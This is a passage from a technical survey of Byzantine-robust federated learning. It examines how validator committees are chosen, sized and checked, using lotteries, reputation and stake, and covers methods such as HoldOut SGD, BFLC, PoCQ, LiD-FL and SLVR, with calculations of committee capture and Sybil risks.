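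Their solution was to change the baseline. Each validator trains the shared model on its own data for one pass, which causes a similar drop in accuracy. The validator then votes against any trainer whose model is more than 8 percentage points less accurate than the validator's own. With this rule and 15% of devices malicious, the shared model reached 87% accuracy, 7.4 times what it reached without a defence but still about 10 points lower than with no attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the attackers' share of the images, which the model never learned properly. But a random 15% of MNIST seems too little to explain a 10-point gap, and the rule may also have rejected honest updates.

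Two features of the experiment made the validators' task easier. Chen and colleagues chose the 8-point threshold from logs that showed which devices were malicious, and a real group has no such logs. Every device also tested models on the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images instead of a small private sample. As a result, the tests took more computation than the extra training. Each validator tested 12 models, which meant processing 120,000 images, while its one training pass covered 3,000.

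A validator could use the other updates in the same round as its baseline, since all the honest ones show the same drop. This would take less computation, and HoldOut SGD's voters rank updates this way without training anything. Chen and colleagues object that a validator can't easily collect all the models in time. But VBFL's validators forward every update to one another, so most of them should have most of the round's updates.

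LBFL, a 2024 system by Qiao and colleagues, also has validators train for one pass, but on less data. It adds credit for the amount of data and number of training passes that clients report, neither of which can be easily checked. Abed and colleagues timed both systems with 20 nodes and a small network of 1.66 million parameters. Validation took each validator 1.53 seconds per round in VBFL and 0.25 in LBFL, compared with 0.13 in their own method, PoCQ, which never runs the model. VBFL's validation added more than 40% to the local training time of about 3.6 seconds.

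The same experiments give some evidence of what the extra work achieves. Four of the 20 nodes were malicious, and the data were images of colon tissue. The first two rows below are averages over five attacks, and the accuracy rows also include a run with no attack. All figures are percentages.

| | VBFL, non-IID | VBFL, IID | LBFL, non-IID | LBFL, IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates left out | 28.9 | 34.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 |
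| Honest updates left out | 7.7 | 35.7 | 76.5 | 45.6 |
| Final accuracy | 76.13 | 78.04 | 70.96 | 77.65 |
| Accuracy with plain averaging | 74.91 | 77.42 | 74.91 | 77.42 |

On IID data, VBFL was no better than chance at telling malicious updates from honest ones, and on non-IID data LBFL was worse than chance. On average, VBFL gained about one point over no defence. Its gain was much larger against reversed updates on non-IID data, where it reached 75.7%, compared with 67.9% for plain averaging.

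These results come from the designers of a rival method and may not be fair to VBFL. Abed and colleagues describe its validators as retraining every update they receive, whereas in Chen and colleagues' algorithm each validator trains once per round and tests the updates as sent. With 72 updates and five local passes, training once would add a fifth to a client's usual training time, while retraining every update would take more than 14 times as long as that usual training. The difference also affects detection. On IID data, Abed and colleagues' version of VBFL caught none of the updates with added noise because, they explain, one pass of retraining repairs the noise before the validator measures it. That repair would not happen if the validator tested the updates as sent.

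### Ways to save

Validators can reduce their work by testing fewer updates, testing several at once, or testing each one less thoroughly. The table shows the resulting work for one member of the 18-member committee in the example above, with 72 updates of 100 MB each and 1,000 examples per member.

| Method | Download per member | Examples tested per member |
|---|---|---|
| Every member tests every update | 7.2 GB | 72,000 |
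| Five validators per update | 2.0 GB | 20,000 |
| Nine averages of eight updates each | 0.9 GB | 9,000 |
| Combined model only | 0.1 GB | 1,000 |
| A cheap filter rejects ten updates first | 7.2 GB | 62,000 |
| 100 examples per test | 7.2 GB | 7,200 |

**Sampling.** The group can assign each update to a few validators instead of the whole committee, but small panels are easier for attackers to control. If each validator has a 30% chance of being dishonest, dishonest validators outnumber honest ones about 16% of the time on a panel of five and 2% of the time on a committee of 18. With 72 updates, attackers would control about 12 panels per round on average. However, a captured panel decides only one update, while a captured committee decides all of them.

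Validators could also test a random fifth of the updates and accept the rest untested. Gauntlet, a system for training language models among strangers, similarly samples participants. A client that misbehaves every round has only an 11% chance of avoiding a test for ten rounds, but a client that needs only one round to do its damage has an 80% chance of not being tested in that round.

Each member can test only the combined model, an option that *FLShield* (2023) mentions and some of the voting schemes described earlier use. Somebody else must then compute the average, or the members will still have to download all the updates. The main drawback is that this test is less sensitive. An update that would lower accuracy by 7 points on its own lowers it by only about 0.1 points when averaged with 71 others. The standard error on 1,000 examples may be 0.7 points, as calculated earlier, so the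 test would miss this update, and an attacker could repeat it every round. The test would detect a large attack, but the members would then have to discard the honest updates along with the bad one or search for the bad one.

Testing groups of updates is a compromise that works well only when attackers are rare. FLShield tests representative models and keeps the updates that contributed to the best ones. Sokhankhosh and colleagues' committee judges one model for each server and its clients. If one client in 72 is malicious, testing nine groups of eight discards only seven honest updates. If 14 are malicious, a random group has a 16% chance of containing none of them, so on average only one or two of the nine groups will be clean. Group testing does let validators work without seeing individual updates, and it may have less overhead than encrypting the updates and testing them in encrypted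 form.

**Filtering by length.** Measuring an update's length takes one pass through its parameters and no test examples. *ByzSFL* (2025) describes norm bounding, which limits the length of each update, as one of the most straightforward checks. If every update that passes the filter still gets a full test, the filter can't admit an update that the test would have rejected. It can reject honest clients with unusual data, though, and it saves only the tests of the updates it rejects. Rejecting ten of 72 updates saves 14% of the testing computation but no bandwidth, because the members must download an update to measure it.

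The saving is larger if the filter replaces the test, but then attackers need only stay within its limits. Reversing an update leaves its length unchanged, so a limit on length misses it. PoCQ also checks direction and caught 91% of reversed updates on non-IID data, but it caught none of the small shifts from *A Little Is Enough*. Those updates aligned more closely with the median update than honest ones did (average cosine 0.69 versus 0.23). VBFL's accuracy test missed them too. Another attack, Min-Max, pushes updates as far as possible without moving them further from any honest update than honest updates are from one another. On IID data, VBFL caught 83% of those and PoCQ 6%, though VBFL also left out 35% of the honest updates.

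Cutting each test from 1,000 examples to 100 saves 90% of the computation but makes the sampling error about three times as large. Under the assumptions used earlier, a validator with 100 examples wrongly rejects an honest update worth one point 33% of the time. A committee can correct most of these errors if its members have independent samples of similar data. The chance that more than half of 18 honest members wrongly reject the same update is about 4%. Late in training, when an honest update might be worth only 0.1 points, each member wrongly rejects it 48% of the time, and the majority does so about a third of the time. Members could instead test every update on 100 examples and use the other 900 only when the result is close. If a quarter of the updates were close, each member would test 23,400 examples instead of 72,000.

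The gradient shortcut in Zeno++ saves even more computation. The validator computes one gradient on its 1,000 examples, which takes about as much work as 3,000 tests, and uses it to check all 72 updates. But the shortcut is reliable only when local training is short. Shorter local training means more rounds, and each round requires a committee member to download 7.2 GB.

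## Choosing honest validators

A small committee reduces the work of validation but is easier to take over, so it matters how the group chooses the members. Published designs choose them by random draw, by election on recent scores, by reputation built up over many rounds, or in proportion to stake. To get onto the committee, an attacker needs many identities if members are drawn at random, good updates if they are elected on scores, time to build a reputation if that is the criterion, or money if selection depends on stake.

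### Drawing lots without a server

A trusted server can pick validators at random, but without one, whoever runs the draw could rig it. The serverless version of Azulay and colleagues' HoldOut SGD therefore uses a lottery from the Algorand blockchain, in which each participant draws their own ticket and everyone else can check it. *Algorand* (2016), an early report on the blockchain, named the technique cryptographic sortition, after the old practice of choosing officials by lot.

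Each participant has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets others check its signatures. In round $t$ it signs the round number. It then feeds the signature into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, along with a label for the role and a random string $S_t$ that everyone knows. If the result is written as a fraction between 0 and 1, participant $i$ becomes a voter when

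$$H(S_t,\ \text{voter},\ \text{signature}_i(t)) < q$$

With 1,000 participants and $q = 0.03$, about 30 become voters. Participants can't draw twice, provided the signature scheme allows only one valid signature per message. They can't lie about the result, because anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash. Nobody else knows who has won until the winners send their votes, so an attacker can't bribe them or knock them offline beforehand. In *Algorand* (Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, 2017), each committee member also sends only one message before a new committee takes over, which leaves little reason to attack members who have revealed themselves.

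An attacker needs more keys to win more seats, and with a third of the keys it gets a third of the seats on average. It could do much better by creating keys after learning $S_t$ and keeping only the winning ones, which would take about 33 attempts per seat when $q$ is 0.03. Azulay and colleagues prevent this by having all participants choose their keys before the group picks the first random string.

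### How large the committee must be

Even a fair lottery sometimes seats too many attackers. Azulay and colleagues calculate how many voters a group needs to make this unlikely over a whole training run. Let $f$ be the Byzantine share of all participants, $N$ the size of the committee and $X$ the number of Byzantine members in it, which averages $fN$. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a random count strays above its average, gives for any positive $\varepsilon$

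$$P\big(X \ge (1+\varepsilon)fN\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 fN}{2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

Byzantine members hold at least half the seats when $X$ reaches $N/2$, so the calculation sets $1+\varepsilon = 1/(2f)$. This makes $\varepsilon$ equal to $(1-2f)/(2f)$ and $2+\varepsilon$ equal to $(1+2f)/(2f)$, and the bound becomes

$$P\left(X \ge \tfrac{N}{2}\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(1-2f)^2}{2(1+2f)}\,N\right)$$

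Over $T$ rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is at most $T$ times as large. Requiring that chance to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \ge \frac{2(1+2f)}{(1-2f)^2}\,\ln\frac{T}{\delta}$$

If a third of the participants are Byzantine, the fraction equals 30. For 1,000 rounds and a 1% risk of failure, the logarithm is 11.5, so the committee needs about 345 members. The proof also needs an honest majority among the proposers, and covering both groups raises the figure to about 366 each. Longer training adds little, since ten times as many rounds require only 69 more members. The share of attackers matters far more:

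| Byzantine share of participants | Committee size for 1,000 rounds and 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43 |
| 20% | 90 |
| 30% | 230 |
| 33.3% | 345 |
| 40% | 1,036 |
| 45% | 4,375 |

The formula overestimates the committee size needed. An exact calculation for a very large population shows that about 160 members are enough when a third of the population is Byzantine. The convergence proof also doesn't require an honest majority, only one honest vote for every accepted proposal. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, attackers can pass one without an honest vote only if they hold two thirds of the seats, and a committee of about 45 members keeps the risk of that below 1% over 1,000 rounds. But if attackers hold just under two thirds of the seats, one honest voter's sampling error is enough to let a corrupt proposal through.

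The experiments used much smaller committees. For CIFAR-10, Azulay and colleagues drew 12 voters from 100 nodes, about 33 of them Byzantine. Byzantine nodes would hold a strict majority of at least seven seats in 5.1% of rounds, or about 51 of the experiment's 1,000 rounds. They would hold eight or more seats in 1.2% of rounds, or about 12, and could then pass any proposal, since a proposal needs about eight votes.

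HoldOut SGD still beat its rivals in that experiment, so an occasional captured round need not ruin a model when the attackers send small shifts. Colluders could do more damage by waiting. Voters know they have won a seat before anyone sends a proposal, so colluders can count their seats, behave well in most rounds and send one enormous update when they hold eight. A committee of 67 voters would have prevented this, because 33 Byzantine nodes can never be a majority of 67, but it would have required more than five times as many tests per round.

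### Electing the clients with the best scores

BFLC elects each committee from the clients whose updates the previous committee accepted. Li and colleagues argue that if the first committee has an honest majority, attackers can never gain a majority on a later one. A harmful update can pass only if more than half the committee supports it, so attackers could gain a majority only if an earlier committee already had a malicious majority, and so on back to the first committee.

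This argument conflates malicious participants with harmful updates. An attacker can train honestly, send good updates and win a seat like anyone else. Li and colleagues consider this case, in which malicious nodes pretend to be normal until they hold more than half the seats. They assume that all nodes perform about equally well, which makes the election equivalent to a random draw. For 1,000 participating nodes, they find that the chance of malicious nodes winning more than half the seats is close to zero unless more than half the nodes are malicious.

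Large committees give that protection. If 30% of 1,000 nodes are malicious, a random committee of 100 has a malicious majority only a few times in a million. But the committee in Li and colleagues' attack experiment had only 18 members. The table gives the chance that attackers win more than half the seats in the committees used in experiments with these two designs, assuming a fresh random draw each round.

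| Committee | Byzantine participants | Chance per round | Chance within 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoldOut SGD on MNIST, 30 of 100 nodes | 33 | 0.5% | 40% |
| HoldOut SGD on CIFAR-10, 12 of 100 nodes | 33 | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| BFLC, 18 of 90 active devices | 27 | 1.1% | 67% |
| BFLC, 18 from a very large pool | 30% | 2.1% | 88% |

Attackers in BFLC can do damage with even fewer seats, because holding nine of the 18 lets them pull the median score halfway between the honest members' scores and their own. In a large pool, they win at least nine seats about 6% of the time.

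One captured committee can be enough to take over BFLC permanently. Its members can accept their accomplices' updates and reject everyone else's, so that only accomplices are eligible for the next committee. BFLC doesn't let members serve twice in a row, so the attackers need two groups of ten to take turns, and 27 malicious devices can supply them. Li and colleagues' argument about honest committees then applies to dishonest ones, with each electing another. Li and colleagues note that the blockchain keeps old models, so the group can restore one from before the attack. Somebody would still have to notice the damage even though the official scores looked normal, and have the authority to order the return.

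Li and colleagues think that electing only the highest scorers would make it much harder for disguised attackers to win seats. That is plausible for an attacker working alone, who would have to train better than most honest clients, but colluders have an easier way. Suppose 27 of them train honestly, average their updates, and each submit the average with a little noise added to hide the copying. Averaging would cut the random error in their updates to about a fifth. The colluders would outscore most honest clients and could take most of the 18 seats in a single round, without waiting for a random draw to favor them. The only drawback for them is that they would improve the shared model until they attacked. Li and colleagues did not test this strategy, since their malicious devices sent random noise.

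### Reputation and credit

Choosing validators by a longer record forces an attacker to behave well for longer before it gains influence. *Blockchain-Empowered Cyber-Secure Federated Learning for Trustworthy Edge Computing* (Moore, Imteaj and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that raises a device's trust score when it sends a sound update on time and lowers it when the update is abnormal or late. After each round, the system uses these scores to choose a new committee that excludes the previous members. The committee scores updates the same way BFLC's does.

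To become a validator, an attacker has to send ordinary-looking updates on time, which a well-connected computer can do more reliably than an honest participant's phone on a poor connection. Moore and colleagues tested the system on NASA's jet-engine sensor data with various amounts of noise and outliers, but with no attackers trying to become validators.

A bad reputation also deters an attacker only if the attacker can't start again under a new name. In this system, any device can register and receive a token that identifies it. Moore and colleagues suggest checking whether devices with low reputations have similar data, which might expose a Sybil attack. But an attacker who wants committee seats would build high reputations for its devices, so this check could miss them.

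*A Platform-Free Proof of Federated Learning Consensus Mechanism for Sustainable Blockchains* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) combines reputation with Algorand's lottery to choose validators. In its system, PF-PoFL, groups of participants called pools compete to train a model, and validators rank the finished models on a test set. The party that commissioned the model publishes a hash of the test set in advance but releases the set only after the training deadline, so pools can't train on it. A participant's chance of becoming a validator depends on credit earned in earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer credit to money because it rewards honest participation and works on blockchains that have no currency.

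The selection rule, as they print it, makes a participant a validator if its hash is at most

$$\frac{c_n}{C}\cdot\frac{V}{K}$$

where $c_n$ is its credit, $C$ the total credit, $V$ the intended number of validators and $K$ the number of public keys taking part. With 1,000 participants of equal credit and an intended committee of 50, each would have a 0.005% chance, and the committee would nearly always be empty. The division by $K$ is probably a slip. Without it, each participant has a 5% chance and the expected size is 50.

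A more serious problem is that validators and pool members can gain credit but never lose it. The reward algorithm gives credit to honest validators, members of the winning pool and members of other pools that do well, and has no rule for taking it away. An attacker can therefore save up credit by behaving well and keep it after misbehaving, though an attacker who is caught earns no credit for that task.

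The rules also reward a participant for posing as many. Every member of a successful pool earns the same credit, however little it contributes, while the pool pays a single participation fee, which it gets back if its model does well. Suppose 300 honest participants earn one credit each for a task. An attacker that trains one good model and enters it as a pool of 150 names earns 150 credits, a third of the 450 awarded. In their security analysis, Wang and colleagues assume that attackers hold less than a third of all credit. They argue that the fee and the credit-weighted lottery prevent Sybil attacks, but that holds only if extra names do not bring extra credit.

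### Who counts as a participant

Every calculation so far starts from a known fraction of dishonest participants, but an attacker can inflate that fraction by creating fake identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Against 67 honest nodes, a single attacker needs 68 identities to form a majority.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard this is to prevent without an authority that vouches for each identity. Two names can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two puzzles in the time that one computer needs for one. Douceur proved that such tests have four weaknesses:

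- An attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants. A test that a cheap phone can pass therefore lets a large server in many times over.
- If the group doesn't test everyone at the same moment, an attacker can pass under one name, then reuse the same computer for the next, without limit. Phones that join only while idle and charging would be hard to test all at once.
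- If existing members can vouch for new ones, enough attackers can vouch for any number of false names. Where three vouchers are enough, three attackers can do it.
- If honest members test newcomers at different times, even one attacker with a weak computer can collect vouchers for several names. With 90 honest members and three vouchers per name, it can get 30.

Douceur also observes that some systems depend on an unacknowledged authority. For instance, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates them. Similarly, a federated learning system that admits only genuine phones would rely on the phone manufacturers or the app store, and a hospital consortium relies on whoever signs the membership agreements.

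BFLC gives this job to managers, the nodes that founded the group. They check every device before it joins, collect its access fee and pay out the rewards. As Li and colleagues describe it, managers check devices against a blacklist of those the group has expelled, so a thousand new names would all pass. The access fee could make that many names expensive, depending on how high it is. Li and colleagues compare capturing BFLC to taking over Bitcoin, and say that attackers would need 51% of the computing resources. But BFLC awards seats to nodes regardless of their computing power, so the comparison holds only if the managers stop one computer from joining as many nodes.

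HoldOut SGD's lottery needs the same kind of control over who can join, because it gives every key one ticket. Azulay and colleagues assume that the participants have already agreed on a set of keys, and their one-third limit applies to that set.

### Weighting the lottery by stake

Algorand doesn't need a membership list because its lottery weights accounts by the coins they hold. *Dandelion* (2021), a paper on blockchain performance, describes how the lottery treats an account with $w$ coins as $w$ sub-users, each with the same small chance $p$ of a seat. The account's number of seats then follows a binomial distribution with mean $wp$. *Deterministic Bounds in Committee Selection* (2024) points out that splitting the coins among several accounts doesn't change the result. With $p = 0.001$, an account with 1,000 coins wins one seat on average, and ten accounts with 100 coins each together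 also average one seat.

Gilad and colleagues therefore replace the assumption that most participants are honest with one that honest users own more than two thirds of the money. An attacker would have to acquire a third of it, which they consider a substantial obstacle, but the difficulty depends on the value of the currency. If all the stake in a small training network is worth $3 million, an attacker needs to buy only $1 million of it, and could sell it afterwards if the attack didn't lower the price. Algorand's weights only stop attackers from multiplying their power through false names. Unlike many systems based on stake, Algorand does not confiscate a cheater's money.

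Wealth is also a poor guide to who will validate well. A committee chosen by wealth tests updates on the data of the wealthy, which may differ from everyone else's, and a rich participant can win seats without having relevant data. Wang and colleagues object that the rich win more seats, earn more rewards and so become richer still. Zhang and colleagues' BDFL instead requires auditors to post collateral before they can join. Bittensor, a blockchain network that hosts open language-model training, weights validators' scores by stake.

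Other scarce resources could replace money. Filecoin, a storage network, weights its lottery by the disk space that participants pledge. The natural choice for federated learning would be the amount of good training data each client holds, but nobody can check that without seeing the data.

### Training with a dishonest majority

If a group can't keep attackers below half, it can look for a method that doesn't need an honest majority. Zeno, FLTrust and Bant rely on the server's own data for this. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, use a server that holds no data and let every client vote. The idea comes from error-correcting codes. When a message is too damaged to recover with certainty, a decoder can still return a short list of candidates that includes the right one. LiD-FL likewise keeps a list of $q$ models and aims to ensure that at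 least one is good. Each round has five steps:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model and returns an update. A Byzantine client can return anything.
3. The server applies the update and adds the resulting model to the list, which now has $q+1$.
4. Every client tests all the models on its own validation data and votes for the one with the lowest loss.
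5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

Suppose 14 of 35 clients are honest and the list has two models, so that each vote is among three models and the least popular is dropped. If all the honest clients vote for the same model, it gets at least 14 votes. To get it dropped, the 21 attackers would have to give each of the other two at least 14 votes, which takes 28. In general, the least popular of $q+1$ models has at most $1/(q+1)$ of the votes, so if honest clients make up a share $\gamma > 1/(q+1)$ and all vote for the same model, they can keep it on the list. A list of $\lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$ models is therefore long enough.

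This protection depends on the honest clients agreeing. Liu and colleagues allow for some disagreement by assuming that each client's estimate of a model's loss is accurate with probability $p$, and their theorem requires $\gamma p^{q+1} > 1/(q+1)$. With 40% honest clients and a list of two, $p$ must be above 94%. A list of four lowers this to 87% but requires more testing. The theorem also assumes IID data and a strongly convex loss. Clients with very different data might prefer different models and split their votes.

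Training is slow because only one client trains in each round. The theorem relies on progress only in rounds when the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability at least $\gamma/q$. This bound is 20% with two models and 40% honest clients, and 4% with five models and 20% honest clients.

Liu and colleagues simulated 35 clients with IID data, 60% of them Byzantine, and tried six attacks. On FEMNIST, a neural network trained with LiD-FL reached between 71% and 73% accuracy under every attack. Plain averaging and three robust aggregation rules never got above 34%, except that the rule limiting the length of updates reached 78% against random noise. LiD-FL's accuracy also depended on how the attackers voted. Under the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, it was 72% when they voted for the worst model and 60% when they spread their votes at random over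 every model except the best.

These figures are for the best model on the final list. Liu and colleagues identified that model by averaging test results from all the clients. A real group with a dishonest majority couldn't trust those reports, so each client would have to choose a model using its own data, and honest clients might choose different ones.

LiD-FL also needs a reliable server and a known minimum share of honest clients. Liu and colleagues cite Sybil attacks as a reason not to assume an honest majority, but a Sybil attack can also push the honest share below any minimum the server assumes. If fake identities reduced honest clients to 1% of the total, the list would need 100 models. Each client would test 101 models per round, and the guaranteed chance of progress in a round would fall to one in 10,000.

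## Checking the validators' verdicts

Choosing committee members by fair lottery doesn't ensure that they report their scores truthfully. If they test updates on their own data, nobody else can repeat the tests. Suppose one hospital reports that an update lowered accuracy by 4 points, while the others measured a small gain. From the report alone, the others can't tell whether the hospital is bad-mouthing a rival or has patients so unusual that the update really does serve them worse. Abed and colleagues explain that an institution might lie because repeated false rejections lower a rival's reputation until the group drops it from the committee, which leaves the liars with more influence and a larger share of any rewards.

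Committees usually limit the effect of bad scores by taking the median or trimmed mean of all the scores. In the table, five validators report how many points of accuracy an honest update gained, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports.

| Reported scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.8 |
| 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, −4.0 | −0.10 | 0.77 | 0.8 |
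| 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, −4.0, −4.0 | −1.02 | −0.77 | 0.8 |
| 1.2, 0.9, −4.0, −4.0, −4.0 | −1.98 | −2.37 | −4.0 |

If the committee accepts any update that scores above zero, one low report is enough to get a good update rejected under the plain mean, two under the trimmed mean and three under the median. An honest validator with unusual data can also report a low score, so two liars and one such hospital can produce the result in the last row.

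Lying validators can also influence the verdict when they are in the minority. If the three honest scores are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.2 and two liars report −4, the median is −0.2. The committee rejects the update, although two of the three honest validators measured a gain. The more the honest scores differ, the further the liars can move the median.

The group could lower the reputation of validators who often disagree with the majority, but that would also punish a hospital with unusual patients. Abed and colleagues add that validators can keep their reputations high if enough of them collude. Other designs try to make false scores detectable, or do not have the validators do the scoring.

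### Publishing the evidence

Abed and colleagues' own system, PoCQ, has validators publish the numbers behind each vote. A round works as follows:

1. Each client trains and publishes a hash of its update, which fixes the update without revealing it. It also publishes the update's length in each of the model's weight matrices. The network in the experiments had four matrices, so this profile is four numbers.
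2. Once everyone's hashes are on the ledger, each client sends its update to between four and six validators. The hash of the previous block determines which ones, so anyone can work out the assignment.
3. Each validator compares the update with the median of the other updates it holds, including its own. It rejects the update if at least two of the four lengths are more than 2.5 times or less than a tenth of the median length. It also rejects the update if its cosine with the median update is below −0.1.
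4. The validator publishes its vote, the four length ratios and the cosine. The group weights the votes by reputation.

Suppose a validator rejects a rival's update and reports that two of its matrices are about three times the usual length. Anyone can recompute the ratios from the profiles in the ledger and find that they are close to 1. The group then expels the validator permanently. Honest nodes can't trigger this penalty by having unusual data. If the group rejects a client's updates often enough, it suspends the client for 5 rounds, then for 10, 20 and 40 rounds for repeat offences.

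Abed and colleagues tested this with 20 nodes, of which three, six or nine voted against every update they received. PoCQ removed all of these validators and no honest nodes. The final model's accuracy was between 75.8% and 76.8%, compared with 77.6% without an attack.

The cosine is harder to check because it depends on the updates, which only the assigned validators hold. A rejected client can challenge the vote against it. The validator must then disclose the updates it used so that anyone can recompute the cosine, and it loses the challenge if it doesn't respond.

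This procedure has two weaknesses that the experiments don't appear to cover. Only a rejected client can bring a challenge, so nobody will challenge a validator that reports a false cosine to approve an accomplice's reversed update. If eight of 20 nodes collude and the assignment is effectively random, a colluder's update has about a 24% chance of going to a five-member panel with a majority of accomplices. A challenge also exposes other clients' updates, which can leak their data. An attacker could send an update that is sure to fail, challenge the verdict and read the updates that the validator discloses, though it would lose some reputation.

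PoCQ rejected far fewer honest participants than VBFL and LBFL, the two systems whose validators train before they judge. With four of 20 nodes malicious, the results across five attacks were:

| | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of excluded updates, non-IID | 58.1% | 39.1% | 18.1% |
| Malicious share of excluded updates, IID | 87.8% | 17.1% | 28.7% |
| Malicious nodes excluded at some point, non-IID | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
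| Honest nodes excluded at some point, non-IID | 4 of 80 | 25 of 80 | 42 of 80 |

The first row is a 49% improvement over VBFL, and the second is a 206% improvement over LBFL. Model accuracy improved less. On non-IID data, PoCQ's average accuracy was 76.8%, which is 0.7 percentage points higher than VBFL's and 1.9 higher than plain averaging's.

PoCQ's validation takes 92% less time than validation in the retraining version of VBFL and half as long as LBFL's, but PoCQ's nodes have more signatures to verify. Excluding local training, a round takes 296 milliseconds in PoCQ and 308 in LBFL.

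To make verdicts checkable, PoCQ does without held-out data. Its validators instead measure how much an update resembles others, so they miss the same attacks that the comparison rules miss. PoCQ caught at least 93% of updates with heavy random noise, but on average it excluded only about 40% of all malicious updates. The Fang attack, which tailors updates to the aggregation rule, got past it 80% of the time on IID data and 92% on non-IID data.

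An attack too weak for PoCQ to detect can apparently still reduce the model's accuracy, though Abed and colleagues argue that such an attack is too weak to matter. With the faintest noise they tried, PoCQ caught 2% of the noisy updates and the model reached 74.7% accuracy, three points below the result with no attack. With noise 16 times stronger, PoCQ caught all of them and accuracy was 77.2%. Some of the gap may be variation between runs.

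Removing bad-mouthers can also give the remaining attackers more influence. When six nodes bad-mouthed and four others used the Fang attack, PoCQ expelled all six bad-mouthers but also suspended four honest nodes. The Fang attackers' share of active nodes rose from 20% (four of 20) to 40% (four of ten), and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

### Scoring updates on hidden data

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) still tests accuracy on clients' private data, but a small set of computing nodes runs the test instead of the clients. Clients send the nodes their updates and some of their examples in scrambled form. The nodes then use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs.

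A client scrambles each number by splitting it into random-looking shares. To hide the number 7 from three nodes, a client could send them 52, 81 and 76. The shares add up to 209, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101, but no single share gives any information about the 7. The nodes can add two hidden numbers by each adding its own shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, which makes running a neural network slow.

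Suppose $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. Each round then has five steps:

1. Every client sends the nodes shares of its update and of a small random sample of its data.
2. For each update, the nodes draw a check committee of $2m+1$ clients at random. The members supply test data and cast no votes.
3. On each member's data, the nodes compute the accuracy of the client's new model minus that of the current shared model.
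4. They sort the $2m+1$ scores, drop the highest $m/2$ and the lowest $m/2$, and average the remaining $m+1$.
5. They keep the fraction $1-m/n$ of updates with the best scores, discard any that are much longer than the median length, and reveal only the combined update.

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, each committee has 21 members and the nodes average the middle 11 scores. The committee always has an honest majority, which would be enough to protect a median but not this trimmed mean. If all ten malicious clients were on one committee and gave an honest update the lowest possible score, the nodes would drop five of those scores and include the other five in the average. The random draw makes this very unlikely, and only about 0.5% of committees would have more than five malicious members. With 20 malicious clients, though, committees would have 41 members and the nodes would drop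 ten scores from each end, but about 12% of committees would have more than ten malicious members. Dropping $m$ scores from each end, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients, would keep these extreme scores out of the average, but it would leave only the median.

Because the nodes do the arithmetic, a validator can't misreport a score, but it can still supply false data, for example by swapping the labels on its images. Scores range from −1 to 1, and Choi and colleagues give a proof that malicious validators can do no better than to score every malicious update 1 and every honest update −1. The scores from honest validators' data don't depend on what the malicious ones supply, so these extreme scores can only raise malicious updates in the ranking and lower honest ones. Any malicious update accepted under another strategy would therefore still be accepted. This lets Choi and colleagues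 test the worst case by having malicious validators choose their scores directly, without searching for corrupted datasets.

The proof sketch covers only which malicious updates get in. An attacker might want to keep out one honest update, such as one from the only hospital that treats a rare disease. If the attacker's validators mark down all honest updates equally, the hospital's ranking among them may hardly change. Marking down only the hospital's update and praising the others would work better, so giving every honest update an extremely low score isn't always the most harmful form of bad-mouthing.

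The experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data, ten of them malicious. Choi and colleagues compared SLVR with four checks that limit an update's length, its distance from a reference update or its direction. All the methods did about equally well against random noise, reversed updates and flipped labels. The team then tested adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 500 rounds.

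| Dataset | SLVR | Best of the four checks | Worst of the four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.4 | 96.5 | 45.4 |
| Clothing images | 83.0 | 79.8 | 58.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 83.6 | 43.1 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 29.1 | 12.2 |

These results are strong evidence that testing on clients' data beats simple geometric checks, but weaker evidence that SLVR would withstand a determined attacker. SLVR accepts the top 90% of models, but the attackers sent a harmful model only if its accuracy on their own data ranked in the top half of the honest models. A bolder attacker might have done more damage. The comparison also included no other method that tests accuracy, such as BFLC's median of private scores.

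Choi and colleagues also tried changing the data during training. Every 100 or 250 rounds, 20 of the 100 clients switched from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. Checks whose limits came from a fixed set of handwritten digits rejected every update from the switched clients as too large. SLVR adapted because its test data changed along with the clients' data. However, Choi and colleagues had turned off SLVR's length limit for this experiment, so the results for its protection and its adaptability come from different settings. A rival check that, like SLVR's, set its limit from the median length also struggled with the new data.

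The accuracy test is slow. Choi and colleagues ran three nodes on one laptop and simulated the network between them. With ten clients and an 11-million-parameter model, the test took 4.4 minutes per round on a simulated local network and 35 minutes on a wide-area one. At the wide-area speed, 500 rounds would take 12 days. With twenty clients, the test took 58 minutes per round on the wide-area network. Each client contributed only ten test examples, so a single client's score could change only in steps of 10 points. A group of 100 clients, ten of them malicious, would need to test 2,100 pairs of model and dataset, compared with 100 pairs in the largest benchmark. These tests can run in parallel on more hardware.

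SLVR also requires that fewer than half of the computing nodes be corrupt. The benchmark used a faster protocol, which also assumes that all three nodes follow the rules, even if they try to read the data. Under that protocol, any two nodes could combine their shares to reconstruct every client's update and test examples. A stronger protocol can detect cheating nodes, but a cheating node could still halt the round. The group must therefore choose node operators who won't collude. Choi and colleagues suggest drawing them from the clients, but leave support for a changing set of nodes to future work.

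### Proving that a test was run correctly

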